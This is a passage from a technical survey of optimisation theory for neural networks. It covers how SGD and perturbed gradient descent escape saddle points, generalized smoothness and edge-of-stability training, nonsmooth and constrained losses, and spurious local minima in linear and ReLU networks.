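Qiu and colleagues proved that SGD with shrinking steps almost surely avoids strict saddles in the limit, even if the noise is zero in some directions or vanishes at the saddle. Like Lee and colleagues' proof for GD, theirs relies on a random starting point rather than on noise to push the iterate away.

If the whole sequence of samples is fixed in advance, SGD becomes a deterministic process whose rule changes at every step, and one can ask which starting points lead to the saddle. The argument for GD doesn't carry over directly, because every GD step keeps the saddle fixed and stretches its surroundings according to the same Hessian, while an SGD step may move a point off the saddle and the Hessian differs from sample to sample.

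The proof, which they call a pathwise Lyapunov–Perron argument after a classical method for unstable systems, deals with this in four stages:

1. Let J_i be the difference between the i-th sample's Hessian at the saddle and the true one, and let η_i be the step size. Add up all the future differences, S_k = η_kJ_k + η_{k+1}J_{k+1} + …, and replace the position x_k, measured from the saddle, by (I − S_k)x_k. In these coordinates, the main part of every step depends on the true Hessian, and the rest is small.
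2. Split the space into the directions in which the true Hessian has negative eigenvalues and all the others.
3. Show that a run can stay near the saddle only if its component in the first group is a particular function of its component in the second. These points form a surface with zero volume.
4. Run the steps backwards, as in the proof for GD, to show that the set of bad starting points also has zero volume.

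This holds for almost every sequence of samples, so a random start avoids the saddles with probability one.

For SGD on a finite dataset, the theorem assumes that the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, and that each example's loss has an L-Lipschitz gradient and a locally Lipschitz Hessian. The step sizes must stay below 1/L, have an infinite sum, and shrink fast enough. Step sizes proportional to 1/k^p meet the last two conditions when p is above 1/2 and at most 1. Mertikopoulos and colleagues allow smaller values of p and any starting point, but they assume noise in every direction.

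Keeping a constant step below 1/L would not be enough. With sample curvatures of 1 and −1.1, L is 1.1, so η = 0.5 is allowed. Each step then multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.55. The product of these two factors is 0.775, which is below 1, so SGD converges to the maximum.

Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for random reshuffling, in which SGD goes through all the examples in a random order before starting again. Random reshuffling is closer to how people train networks than drawing each example independently. The earlier proofs don't cover it because the samples within a pass depend on one another.

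All of this concerns the limit, which may be irrelevant to a run of realistic length. In the example with a = 0.5 and ξ = ±1.5, if the k-th step size is 0.4/k, x typically grows by a factor of about K^{0.2} after K steps. In most runs, x takes more than 10²⁵ steps to get from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5.

### Moving between saddles in deep linear networks

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines how sampling noise affects training that passes a series of saddles. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, and some of its saddles are not strict. Most of the networks had two or four layers of 12 × 12 matrices. The task was to reproduce a fixed target matrix with singular values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, which measure how strongly it acts along three separate directions. The weights started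 near zero, and SGD used one new random example per step, with η = 0.005. The researchers compared SGD with GD on a large fixed dataset, GD with artificial isotropic noise, and GD with artificial Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the sampling error.

Under GD, such a network learns the largest singular value first, then the next, with a plateau in the loss before each. SGD kept the order and the plateaus but usually took longer to learn each value. The researchers conclude that the noise affects the timing but not the basic order.

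They also calculated how the noise changes along the way, assuming that the layers stay balanced and that the directions don't mix. Let s be a singular value of the target and w the network's current value for it. With K layers and no errors in the labels, the variance of the noise in w is proportional to

(s − w)² · w^{4(K−1)/K}.

The predicted noise is zero before the network has learned anything about the direction and zero again once w = s. It peaks at w = s/2 for two layers and at w = 0.6s for four. In the experiments, the noise followed this pattern fairly well, even though the assumptions held only approximately. Label errors leave some noise at the end of training, so w fluctuates around its final value instead of settling.

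The noise therefore vanishes at the starting saddle, but this didn't trap SGD. The reason may be the same as in a network of width one with two small, equal weights, where an example with input z multiplies each weight by about 1 + ηsz². This factor is never below 1, so no example pulls the weights back towards zero. For s = 1 and η = 0.005, the noise slows their growth by only about half a per cent. The noise has more effect in wider networks, where the examples also mix directions and label errors can push the weights back towards zero. But the experiment used a small step size, so it gives little evidence about the large steps for which Ziyin and colleagues found convergence to saddles.

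The continuous-time approximation also predicted the order of learning more accurately than its speed. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all three values, while the simulated process with matching noise took about 30. Chen and colleagues' threshold relies on the same kind of approximation, so it may be unreliable for discrete steps.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Wang and Jacot showing that, in linear networks with a penalty on large weights, SGD can jump from a matrix of higher rank to one of lower rank but not back, whereas isotropic noise allows jumps in both directions. They also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and transformers trained on new data at every step. Switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as low noise throughout, so any lasting effect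 of the noise in those runs was small.

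## Losses that are less smooth than the theorem requires

All the time bounds so far rely on constants ℓ and ρ that hold at every point the algorithm visits. A neural network's loss usually has no such constants over the whole parameter space, and the curvature along the training path depends on the starting point, the stage of training and the step size.

### Curvature grows with the weights

Consider again a network with one unit per layer and no nonlinearity. With two weights u and v, and an input and a label of 1, half the squared error is

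f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

Every point with uv = 1 is a global minimum. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v², so the largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) but about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). No finite ℓ bounds the curvature at all these minima. The third derivatives include 2u and 2v, so no finite ρ bounds them either.

The curvature grows faster with more layers. With k weights, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2k, and if all the weights equal a large number w, the curvature grows roughly as w^{2k−2}. In a ten-layer network, doubling the weights multiplies the curvature by about 260,000.

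### How curvature varies during training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, proposed a weaker condition that lets the curvature grow with the slope:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖.

This condition is called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. Setting L₁ = 0 gives the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The running example satisfies (L₀, L₁)-smoothness on the whole plane with L₀ = 5.1 and L₁ = 1, because its slope grows as |y|³ while its curvature grows only as y².

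The idea came from an experiment with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network for text. The researchers estimated how fast the gradient was changing at each stage of training. The estimates varied greatly and tended to be larger where the gradient was longer, probably because the gradient and the Hessian of a layered network contain many of the same products of weights.

Under this condition, a fixed step size must be small enough for the most sharply curved region that GD might visit. Gradient clipping avoids this problem by shortening the step when the gradient is large. For clipped GD, Zhang and colleagues proved a first-order bound of 20L₀(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps plus a term that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. With a fixed step size, the worst-case number of steps grows almost in proportion to the largest gradient norm among points whose loss is no higher than at the start.

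Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, corrected errors in the proof of that last result. They also found the same relation between slope and curvature in a two-layer and a six-layer transformer. The constants in this relation differed widely between layers, and even between individual parameters, so they proposed a version of it with separate constants for each parameter.

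More recent measurements cover larger models but complicate the picture. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, point out that the gradient sometimes gets longer early in training while the curvature falls. They therefore bound the curvature by the loss instead:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(x) − f*).

In language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the relation between estimated curvature and loss was close to linear for much of early training. Two image models showed the same trend with more scatter. The estimates are rough because the formula compares gradients from two different mini-batches and divides by the length of the step. That length was at most 0.0001 in the language runs, so any difference between the batches' gradients is multiplied by at least 10,000.

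The relation between curvature and loss also reverses later in training. When Alimisis and colleagues trained the smallest model with larger steps, the curvature fell during roughly the first 20 per cent of the total reduction in loss, then rose while the loss kept falling. An upper bound on the curvature that increases with the loss can still hold, but it must be high enough to cover the sharp regions at the end of training, so it is loose at the beginning.

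*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) fits (L₀, L₁)-smoothness separately to groups of parameters in a 124-million-parameter language model. Norms chosen for each group gave a better fit than the Euclidean norm, which the PGD theorem uses. For the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, the fitted values were L₀ ≈ 0 and L₁ ≈ 1.3. If L₀ were zero everywhere, the curvature in that layer would vanish at every stationary point, so no direction within the layer could make a saddle strict. The fit describes the points that training passed through, so it may be wrong near saddles.

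All these experiments concern the gradient's rate of change, so they provide evidence about ℓ and none about ρ.

### Bounding the curvature by the loss

In *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity*, Cao, Chen and colleagues extend the escape theorems to losses without global constants. Let F be the loss, shifted so that its minimum is zero. They assume that two non-decreasing functions ρ₁ and ρ₂ exist such that, at every point x,

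- the Hessian has norm at most ρ₁(F(x));
- the third derivatives have norm at most ρ₂(F(x)), or the Hessian satisfies a similar Lipschitz condition within some fixed distance of x.

They call this self-bounding regularity. Every (L₀, L₁)-smooth loss satisfies the condition on the Hessian, with ρ₁(F) = 1.5L₀ + 4L₁²F.

In the running example, F = x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4, so y² ≤ 1 + 2√F. This gives ρ₁(F) = 2 + 6√F and ρ₂(F) = 6√(1 + 2√F).

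The proof for plain GD shows how the argument works. Write F₀ for the loss at the start.

1. **Bound the slope.** A steep slope at a point with low loss and limited curvature would carry the loss below zero, which is impossible. The slope is therefore at most ρ₀(F(x)) for some non-decreasing function ρ₀. When ρ₁ is a constant ℓ, this function is √(2ℓF).
2. **Bound the curvature nearby.** From any point with loss at most F₀, a move of length up to 1/ρ₀(F₀ + 1) raises the loss by at most 1. The curvature along the way is therefore at most ρ₁(F₀ + 1).
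3. **Choose the step size.** Set η = 1/A, where A is the largest of 1, ρ₀(F₀ + 1), ρ₀(F₀)ρ₀(F₀ + 1) and ρ₁(F₀ + 1). Each GD step is then short enough for the bound in step 2 to apply, and the descent lemma guarantees a decrease of at least ε²/(2A) while the gradient is longer than ε.
4. **Repeat.** The new point has a lower loss than the old one, so the same bounds and the same η still work there.

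GD never leaves the region where these constants hold, and it reaches an ε-first-order stationary point within 2AF₀/ε² steps.

A perturbation can raise the loss, so PGD needs one change. Cao and colleagues treat the perturbation and the gradient steps that follow it as one block. Every block starts at a point with loss at most F₀, and the escape argument uses only points near that start, where the derivatives are bounded. With high probability, the block either lowers the loss by an amount of order ε^{1.5}, up to logarithms, or starts at an approximate second-order stationary point. If the loss falls, the next block also starts with loss at most F₀.

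This implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PGD reaches a point with slope at most ε and λ_min ≥ −√ε within O(ε⁻² log⁴(d/(εδ))) steps. The curvature tolerance no longer includes ρ because no global ρ exists.

Fang and colleagues' restarted SGD keeps its rate of ε^{−3.5}, up to logarithms, under two conditions. The sampling error must be bounded at any given loss, though the bound may grow with the loss. Each sample's Hessian must have a bound that depends only on the loss and the length of that sample's gradient.

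The price is that the step size and the hidden constants depend on the starting loss. For the running example, the proof for plain GD gives these values:

| Start (x, y) | F₀ | ρ₁(F₀) | ρ₂(F₀) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.565 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 21 |
| (0, 3) | 16 | 26 | 18 | 1,480 |
| (0, 10) | 2,450 | 299 | 60 | 2.9 million |

By Wright's argument, plain GD in this example is already safe with η = 1/ρ₁(F₀). When GD starts from (0, 10), the proof's step size is about 9,500 times smaller.

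A user doesn't need to know these functions, because a search that repeatedly halves η will find a workable value. But the largest workable η does depend on the starting loss. On w⁴, GD converges only if η is below 1/(2w₀²), where w₀ is the starting point, so starting at 10 instead of 1 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.005. On w², the limit is 1 for every starting point. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with powers from 2 to 6.

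The condition covers some well-known problems, including phase retrieval, but it fails for the two-weight network. The minima with uv = 1 all have zero loss, but some have arbitrarily large curvature, so no function of the loss can bound it. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness fails for the same reason, since the slope is also zero at all these minima.

Adding a penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) on large weights fixes this, because a low loss then implies small weights. The Hessian has norm at most 1 + λ + 4F/λ, where F is now the penalised loss without any shift. With λ = 0.01, this bound rises by 400 for each unit of loss. Alimisis and colleagues prove similar bounds for two-layer networks with such a penalty, and for deep linear networks whose layers stay balanced in size.

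Even without a penalty, GD may stay in a well-behaved region. On the two-weight loss, each step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². As long as η|uv − 1| is at most √2, the imbalance cannot grow, so GD doesn't drift towards the very sharp minima. This can't be deduced from the loss alone, so a proof has to track the imbalance as well.

### Training at the edge of stability

The PGD theorem also requires η to be at most about 1/ℓ, so the largest Hessian eigenvalue, called the sharpness, must stay below about 1/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness typically exceeds this limit when neural networks are trained with GD.

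*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sharpness usually changes during training with a constant step size η. The sharpness first falls, then rises steadily to about 2/η (progressive sharpening), and then oscillates around that value (the edge of stability).

Smaller steps do not necessarily help, because they raise the threshold 2/η and the sharpness often rises to that level. But according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), this progressive sharpening occurs only if the sharpness would settle above its initial level and the step size leaves room for it to rise.

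Similar behaviour appears in language models, although the relevant measure of sharpness depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's step, so the Hessian must be rescaled in the same way. With Adam's momentum constant at 0.9, the threshold is 19 times as high as for GD. Kalra and colleagues found that the rescaled sharpness of small GPT-style models reached this threshold and followed it as the step size changed. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a corresponding result for a 130-million-parameter model trained with Muon, using a measure of sharpness suited to that optimiser's updates.

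Kalra and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute to study OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They increased the step along the training direction until the loss rose, and took 2 divided by that step size as the sharpness. After an early drop, this measure rose through the rest of training. The threshold also rose, because the training step size was shrinking. The result shows progressive sharpening at this scale, but it doesn't show that the model reached the edge of stability.

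At the edge, the proof for PGD loses its link between distance and decrease. For a general step size, the descent lemma gives

‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖² ≤ (η/(1 − ηℓ/2)) · (f(x_t) − f(x_{t+1})),

as long as η is below 2/ℓ. With η = 1/ℓ, the factor in front is 2η. If ℓ is 95 per cent of 2/η, the factor is 20η, and it grows without limit as ℓ approaches 2/η. From there on, "improve or localize" fails, and so does the final count of steps. Cao and colleagues' argument fails too, because it needs the loss at the end of each block to be no higher than at the start.

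The part of the proof that compares two nearby runs is more robust. It needs every eigenvalue of I − ηH to have absolute value at most 1 + ηγ, where −γ is the most negative curvature. This holds as long as the sharpness is at most 2/η + γ. Negative curvature therefore still drives the runs apart at the edge of stability, but the proof no longer shows that either run lowers the loss.

The loss does not always rise when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a quadratic approximation, the curvature along the gradient determines whether a GD step of size η lowers the loss, and this curvature is lower than the sharpness unless the gradient points along the sharpest direction. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss could still fall early in training at step sizes of up to 40 divided by the sharpness.

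When the loss does rise, GD often recovers. In the two-weight network with η = 0.5, for example, the sharpness threshold is 4. If GD starts at (2.2, 0.46), next to a minimum with a sharpness of about 5, the error uv − 1 changes sign and grows at each step, and the loss rises from 0.00007 to 0.41 after 11 steps. But large errors shrink the imbalance u² − v², which lowers the sharpness. After 20 steps the loss is below 0.00001, and GD is settling at a different minimum, with a sharpness of about 2.9.

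Theorists now have several accounts of training at the edge:

- Damian and colleagues proposed self-stabilisation in 2023, in which oscillations along the sharpest direction push GD towards flatter regions, much as in this example.
- Cohen and colleagues' central flows, from 2025, describe a smooth path that follows the average of the oscillating iterates.
- *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold by comparing consecutive steps. Each step equals the previous one multiplied by I − ηH, where H is the average Hessian between the two points. A curvature of 2/η therefore reverses the step without changing its length.

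*Product-Stability* (2026) goes further and proves that GD converges at the edge of stability in some settings. But describing the oscillations or proving convergence does not by itself bound the time to escape a saddle. Musat and Boumal's theorem on almost every step size still applies at the edge when the loss is smooth enough, but it concerns only the limit.

### Losses with kinks

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. For a single ReLU neuron with weight w, an input of 1 and a label of 1, the squared loss is ½(max(0, w) − 1)². Its slope is 0 for negative w and close to −1 for small positive w, so neither the gradient nor the Hessian exists at w = 0. The gradients at −10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ differ by about 1, so the smoothness constant ℓ would have to be at least about 500,000. Points closer to zero on either side require ever larger values, so no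 finite ℓ works.

The escape proof compares two runs and expresses the difference between their gradients as an average Hessian times the displacement between them. This formula fails when a kink lies between the runs, even if the Hessian exists at both points. A computer can nearly always calculate a Hessian, because a random point almost never lies exactly on a kink. Smooth activation functions remove the kinks, but curvature still grows with the weights.

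For some nonsmooth losses, saddle avoidance still has a clear meaning. Davis and Drusvyatskiy considered functions that have a kink across a surface but are smooth along it. At an active strict saddle, the loss curves downward along that surface. Replacing x²/2 with |x| in the running example gives

f(x, y) = |x| + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

The surface here is the y-axis, and the origin is an active strict saddle because the loss falls along the axis in both directions.

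Proximal methods suit this structure because they handle the kink exactly. With η = 0.1, a proximal gradient step moves x towards zero by 0.1, or sets it to zero if x is already within 0.1, and takes an ordinary GD step in y. Starting from x = 0.8, x reaches zero after 8 steps and stays there, while a small y grows by about 10 per cent per step. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that proximal methods avoid active strict saddles from almost every starting point. The definition of an active strict saddle excludes the earlier counterexample, −x|x|/2.

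Earlier work with stochastic gradients needed noise in every direction and added a small random linear term to the loss, so its guarantee applied to minima of a slightly different function. Qiu and colleagues' modified proximal method needs neither. It almost surely does not converge to an active strict saddle of the original loss, but they give no time bound. They consider a smooth loss plus a nonsmooth penalty, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values. ReLU kinks arise inside the network, so they don't fit this form.

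Lei, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity*, instead change the definition of the target. They consider losses whose gradient is locally Lipschitz but whose Hessian may not exist at some points. For a chosen radius δ, they collect the Hessians that exist within δ of x, along with the limits and averages of these matrices. The point x meets their definition if its gradient is small and, for every direction, at least one matrix in the collection has curvature no lower than −ε₂ in that direction.

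Every local minimum passes this test with ε₂ = 0, but so do some other points. For example, zero is not a local minimum of −x|x|/2, but it passes because the collection there contains curvatures from −1 to 1. The result can also depend on δ. For the earlier function, with curvature −1 within a distance w of zero and 1 beyond it, zero fails if δ < w and ε₂ < 1, but passes if δ ≥ w. The test therefore does not detect this region of negative curvature when it is too narrow, much as a bound on ρ would rule it out.

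Lei and colleagues' algorithm averages the loss over Gaussian perturbations of x, which produces a function with a continuous Hessian, and then applies a version of Nesterov and Polyak's method. The algorithm uses only values of the loss. Its time bound requires a globally Lipschitz gradient and a condition on how the loss grows. Lei and colleagues know of no earlier time bound for general losses that are differentiable but not twice differentiable. The result does not cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous.

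### Constraints on the parameters

A constraint changes what counts as a second-order stationary point, since the loss may fall only in directions that the constraint forbids. Under the weaker of the two definitions in use, curvature matters only along directions that keep every active constraint exactly tight. The stronger definition also includes directions that lead back into the allowed region. For the loss −x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the point x = 0 meets the weaker definition because no movement keeps x at 0, but it fails the stronger one because moving right lowers the loss.

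Even checking the stronger condition is coNP-hard in many dimensions. If the variables must be non-negative and the loss is a quadratic xᵀMx, checking the condition at the origin means deciding whether the loss is ever negative. Replacing each variable with a square turns this into the same problem for the fourth-degree polynomials built from M. Some methods for the weaker condition run in time polynomial in 1/ε.

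Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate second-order stationary point under either definition is PLS-hard, even on a square in two dimensions. The problem remains hard when the loss, its gradient and its Hessian all have Lipschitz constant 1 and every approximate first-order point lies well inside the square, so the boundary doesn't cause the difficulty. As in the unconstrained case, this hardness result does not contradict time bounds that are polynomial in 1/ε.

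Second-order points appear harder to find than first-order ones here, unlike in the unconstrained case. On a bounded region with flat sides, finding a first-order point is complete for CLS, a subclass of PLS for problems that continuous local-improvement methods can solve. Unless CLS equals PLS, no deterministic method with an efficient and continuous update rule can guarantee that it stops only at second-order points.

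The function (x² − 1)² on the interval from −2 to 2 illustrates the obstacle. It has a local maximum at 0, so any rule that always moves downhill must move left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the rule is also continuous, it must stay at 0 when it starts there. This restriction doesn't apply to PGD because its perturbations are random.

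## When an approximate local minimum is a good solution

On a general loss, an approximate local minimum can be much worse than the global minimum. For example, if we add 0.1y to the running example, the minimum near y = 0.95 has a loss of −0.15 and the one near y = −1.05 has a loss of −0.35. PGD may end at either.

Some losses exclude bad endings of this kind because they have two properties:

- Every local minimum is a global minimum.
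- Every other stationary point is a strict saddle.

Jin and colleagues point out that the second property makes every second-order stationary point a local minimum, and the first makes every local minimum global. PGD therefore solves the problem from any starting point, as long as ε is small enough for the loss.

### Finding the leading eigenvector

Let M be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0 and unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. To find v₁, minimise

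f(x) = ½‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where the norm squared is the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying out gives f(x) = ½‖x‖⁴ − xᵀMx + ½Σλᵢ², so

∇f(x) = 2(‖x‖²x − Mx) and ∇²f(x) = 2(‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M).

Both properties follow in three steps:

1. The gradient is zero when Mx = ‖x‖²x. Either x = 0, or x is an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are all different, the nonzero solutions are ±√λᵢvᵢ.
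2. Suppose x is zero or belongs to an eigenvalue below λ₁. Then x is perpendicular to v₁, and the curvature along v₁ is 2(‖x‖² − λ₁). This is negative because ‖x‖² is either zero or the smaller eigenvalue. All these points are therefore strict saddles.
3. Only ±√λ₁v₁ remain. The loss grows without limit as x gets longer, so a global minimum exists, and it must be one of these two points. Since f(x) = f(−x), both are global minima.

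For the diagonal matrix M with entries 3 and 1, the stationary points are:

| Point | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | −6, −2 | Local maximum |
| (0, ±1) | 4.5 | −4, 4 | Saddle |
| (±√3, 0) | 0.5 | 12, 4 | Global minimum |

Jin and colleagues add that, under technical conditions, every ε-second-order stationary point is close to a global minimum if ε is polynomially small. The required ε depends on the gap between λ₁ and λ₂. If the entries of M are 3 and 2.99, the saddle at (0, ±√2.99) has curvature of only −0.02. With the constant ρ = 12√Γ for low-rank factorisation and Γ = 3, ε must be below about 0.00002 to exclude this saddle. With a larger ε, PGD might return it. Its loss is only 0.03 above the minimum, but it is perpendicular to the eigenvector the user wanted.

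### Tensor decomposition

Ge and colleagues proved both properties for a problem with far more minima. A fourth-order tensor T is an array with four indices, and theirs has the form

T = Σ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ,

where a₁, …, a_d are unknown perpendicular unit vectors. The task is to find these vectors. One application is independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources.

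The obvious approach is to choose unit vectors u₁, …, u_d and minimise the squared difference between T and the tensor they produce. Ge and colleagues could not tell whether this loss has the strict saddle property, so they designed another:

Σ_{i≠j} T(uᵢ, uᵢ, uⱼ, uⱼ), where T(u, u, w, w) = Σ_k (a_k·u)²(a_k·w)².

This loss is never negative, and it is zero only if no a_k has a nonzero component along two different u's. Each of the d vectors u must have a nonzero component along at least one a_k, and there are only d a_k's, so each u equals a different a_k or its negative. The u's can come in any order and with either sign, so there are 2^d·d! global minima, or about 3.7 billion for d = 10.

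With d = 2, one can check the whole loss by hand. If u₁ and u₂ make angles θ₁ and θ₂ with a₁, the loss simplifies to 1 + cos(2θ₁)cos(2θ₂). It has three kinds of stationary point:

- If the two vectors lie along different components, the loss is 0 and both curvatures are 4. These are the eight global minima.
- If both lie along the same component, the loss is 2, its maximum, and both curvatures are −4.
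- If both lie halfway between the components, at odd multiples of 45°, the loss is 1 and the curvatures are 4 and −4. These 16 points are strict saddles.

For general d, Ge and colleagues proved that every local minimum is one of the 2^d·d! solutions. The loss also has the numerical version of the strict saddle property, with α = 1 and the other thresholds polynomial in 1/d. Their noisy method for this problem rescales each vector to length one after every step.

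In simulations with d = 10, the method always converged within 10,000 steps on the new loss. On the reconstruction error, it sometimes didn't converge in that time and often made little progress for long periods. One loss can therefore be much harder to optimize than another for the same task, even when both have the same global minima.

### Matrix recovery and phase retrieval

Jin and colleagues list several more problems with both properties, under mild conditions and sometimes with an extra penalty term. Three well-known ones have these conditions:

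- In matrix sensing, each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The measurements must roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, since otherwise two very different matrices could produce almost the same data. Enough random Gaussian measurements satisfy this with high probability.
- Matrix completion fills in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. The known entries must be numerous and randomly placed, and the matrix must not be concentrated in a few rows or columns. If it had a single nonzero entry, for instance, the known entries would probably all be zero. The loss also needs a penalty that discourages very large rows in the factors.
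- For phase retrieval, the proof assumes random Gaussian measurements, whose number must exceed the dimension of the signal by a logarithmic factor. Because the measurements lack signs or phases, one can recover the signal only up to an overall sign or phase.

The rank that the model allows matters too, as the matrix sensing experiment of Ma and colleagues showed.

A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. Dragomir and colleagues call a loss benignly nonconvex if it has no spurious minima, though it may have saddles. Their examples include linear neural networks.

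### Deep linear networks

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that the squared loss of a linear network has no spurious minima, whatever its depth and width. The proof assumes that the data matrices have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that a certain matrix computed from the data has distinct eigenvalues. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) extends the result to many other differentiable losses, if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) shows that the result can fail without differentiability, by giving a convex loss for which even a two-layer linear network has a spurious minimum.

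Linear networks with three or more weight matrices lack the other property, because some of their saddles are not strict. The smallest example fits a product of three weights to 1:

f(w₁, w₂, w₃) = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)².

Each first derivative contains a product of two weights, and each second derivative contains at least one weight, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin. But if all three weights equal t, the loss is ½ − t³ + ½t⁶, which falls as t increases from zero. The origin is therefore a saddle with no negative Hessian eigenvalue. It is a second-order stationary point for every ε, so PGD can stop there, with a loss of ½, and still satisfy its guarantee.

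With only two weights, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has curvatures 1 and −1 at the origin, so the saddle there is strict. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows the same contrast for weight matrices. Kawaguchi proved that saddles without negative curvature can occur only where the product of the middle matrices has a lower rank than the narrowest hidden layer allows. In the three-weight example, this means w₂ = 0.

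GD is much slower with three weights than with two. If all the weights start at 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.1, GD takes 139 steps to raise two weights to 0.5, exactly as for y in the running example. With three weights, each step adds only about 0.1w² to each weight w, so GD takes about 10 million steps.

A random start still avoids the origin in this example, at least in the limit of small steps. In that limit, GD keeps w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² constant, so it can converge to the origin only if all three weights start with the same absolute value. The remaining saddles have exactly one nonzero weight, c, and a curvature of −|c|, so they are strict.

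### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Kawaguchi extended the result to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on at random, independently of the input. In a real ReLU network, the input determines which paths are on, so the extension is weak evidence about such networks.

Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that spurious minima exist even in a favourable setting. A fixed target network with k neurons produces the labels, and a second network is trained to match it. Both have the form Σ max(0, wᵢ·x), the inputs are Gaussian, and the target's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is half the expected squared error, so limited data is not a problem, and a loss of zero is possible.

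The proof started from points where gradient descent had stopped at a positive loss. For each point, Safran and Shamir used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third derivatives. When the gradient is tiny and the curvature is clearly positive, the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so the sphere must enclose a local minimum. For k = 6, the sphere's radius was about 10⁻⁷ and the smallest eigenvalue was 0.0047. They found spurious minima for every k from 6 to 20.

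They also ran GD 1,000 times for each network size, and recorded how often it ended at a verified spurious minimum:

| Neurons in the target, k | k neurons in the trained network | k + 1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Networks trapped at these spurious minima still account for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the labels. Their average loss was 0.025 for k = 6 and 0.033 for k = 20, whereas always predicting the average label would give a loss of about 0.17k, which is 1.0 and 3.4 respectively. At the minimum for k = 6, five neurons nearly match their targets and the sixth points largely away from its own.

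### Extra neurons and skip connections

The usual reply is that real networks are larger than they need to be. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, no run with at least two extra neurons (k + 2 or more, up to a total of 20) ended at a spurious minimum. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this by showing that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of spurious minima into saddles.

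Extra neurons do not always help. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a target with two inputs and three neurons, whose unit weight vectors point at 0°, 150° and 240°. The trained network has a spurious minimum at every width from three upwards. They extend the minimum from three neurons to more by replacing one neuron with several copies that point in the same direction and share its weight. In many networks, moving such copies apart would lower the loss, but here the curvature prevents it.

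For targets of this kind, a small change to the architecture works better than extra width. A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the network's output, where training also adjusts b. Since max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, a ReLU network is the sum of a network with the activation |z|/2 and a linear function. Its loss likewise splits into two terms:

(loss with the activation |z|/2) + ⅛‖Σsᵢwᵢ − Σt_kv_k‖².

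Here sᵢ and wᵢ are the weight and direction of each trained neuron, and t_k and v_k are those of each target neuron. The last term measures the error in the linear part. With a skip connection, b can correct that error for any values of sᵢ and wᵢ, so the term no longer constrains the neurons.

Zimmermann and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that, with the skip connection, no spurious minimum has non-negative output weights. The proofs assume that the target's output weights are positive, that its directions lie in a plane, and that the trained network is at least as wide as the target. They expect the result to hold without the restriction to a plane. It covers only one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, and they note that it does not prove that any particular algorithm converges.

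Width may help mainly by changing where training ends. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks with many inputs, trained by SGD on new data at every step. They showed that the local minima correspond to attractive fixed points of SGD, so a run that comes close enough to one stays there. As the network gets wider, SGD reaches global minima more easily and converges to spurious local minima less often.

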